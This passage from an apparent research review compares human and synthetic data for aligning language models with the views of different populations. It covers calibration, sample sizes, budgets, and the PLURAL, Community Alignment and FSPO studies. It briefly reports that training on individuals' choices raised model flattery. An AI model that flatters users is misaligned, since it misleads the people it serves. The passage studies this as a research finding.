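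Training on polls also reduced the model's general knowledge, while training on game-show answers improved it but led the model to stop jokes before the punchline. These results come from a workshop paper on a one-billion-parameter model, and larger models may be more stable. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trained models on a wider range of tasks to preserve variety. Its models had the best-calibrated probabilities in 9 of 15 comparisons. Ordinary instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, made calibration worse in all 10 comparisons for two model families. Instruction tuning may therefore cause some of the uniformity among personas.

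### How much human data grounding needs

How much human data is needed depends on which error it has to correct. About 30 people were enough to restore variety in one experiment, but 115 were not enough to reproduce all the relationships between beliefs and decisions. The number of questions also matters when predicting answers to new ones. Jo's model learned from about a thousand questions and transferred best between related topics, so a developer who wants principles about AI behaviour should collect at least some human answers about AI behaviour instead of relying on surveys about religion or work.

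Agarwal and colleagues chose 100 respondents per country for PLURAL because that is enough to match a country's demographics closely. It is less adequate for representing opinions. If half of a population holds a view, a random sample of 100 estimates that share with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If 2% hold it, there is a 13% chance that nobody in the sample does. Generating thousands of examples from the same 100 people does not reduce the margin of error or the chance of missing a view.

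The studies seem to disagree about whether human data is worth its cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal budgets and found that $200 to $400 of synthetic data already gave strong results. Human data caught up on helpfulness only at budgets about a hundred times larger, and it never caught up on summarising. But those tests measure the quality of answers, on which people agree far more than they do about values, so a model can do well on them without learning which people want what.

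A second apparent conflict is that PLURAL's machine-written examples reduced the error for India and Brazil more than Community Alignment's human choices did, although PLURAL had fewer examples. Evaluators preferred the PLURAL model in India (62%) but were almost evenly split in Brazil (52%). The GLOBE dilemmas require a decision that reveals a country's typical values, and PLURAL's answers give reasons for such decisions. Community Alignment records which answers individuals liked, sometimes for their style. When Kirk and colleagues trained models on such choices, flattery rose by half a point on a ten-point scale.

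Synthetic users may be more useful for teaching a model how to adapt than for deciding what it should value. *FSPO* (2025) trained a model on synthetic users' preferences so that it could learn a new user's preferences from a few choices, then tested it with 50 real people, who first made such choices. In this design, errors in the synthetic users can make the model worse at adapting, but the preferences it adapts to come from the person using it.
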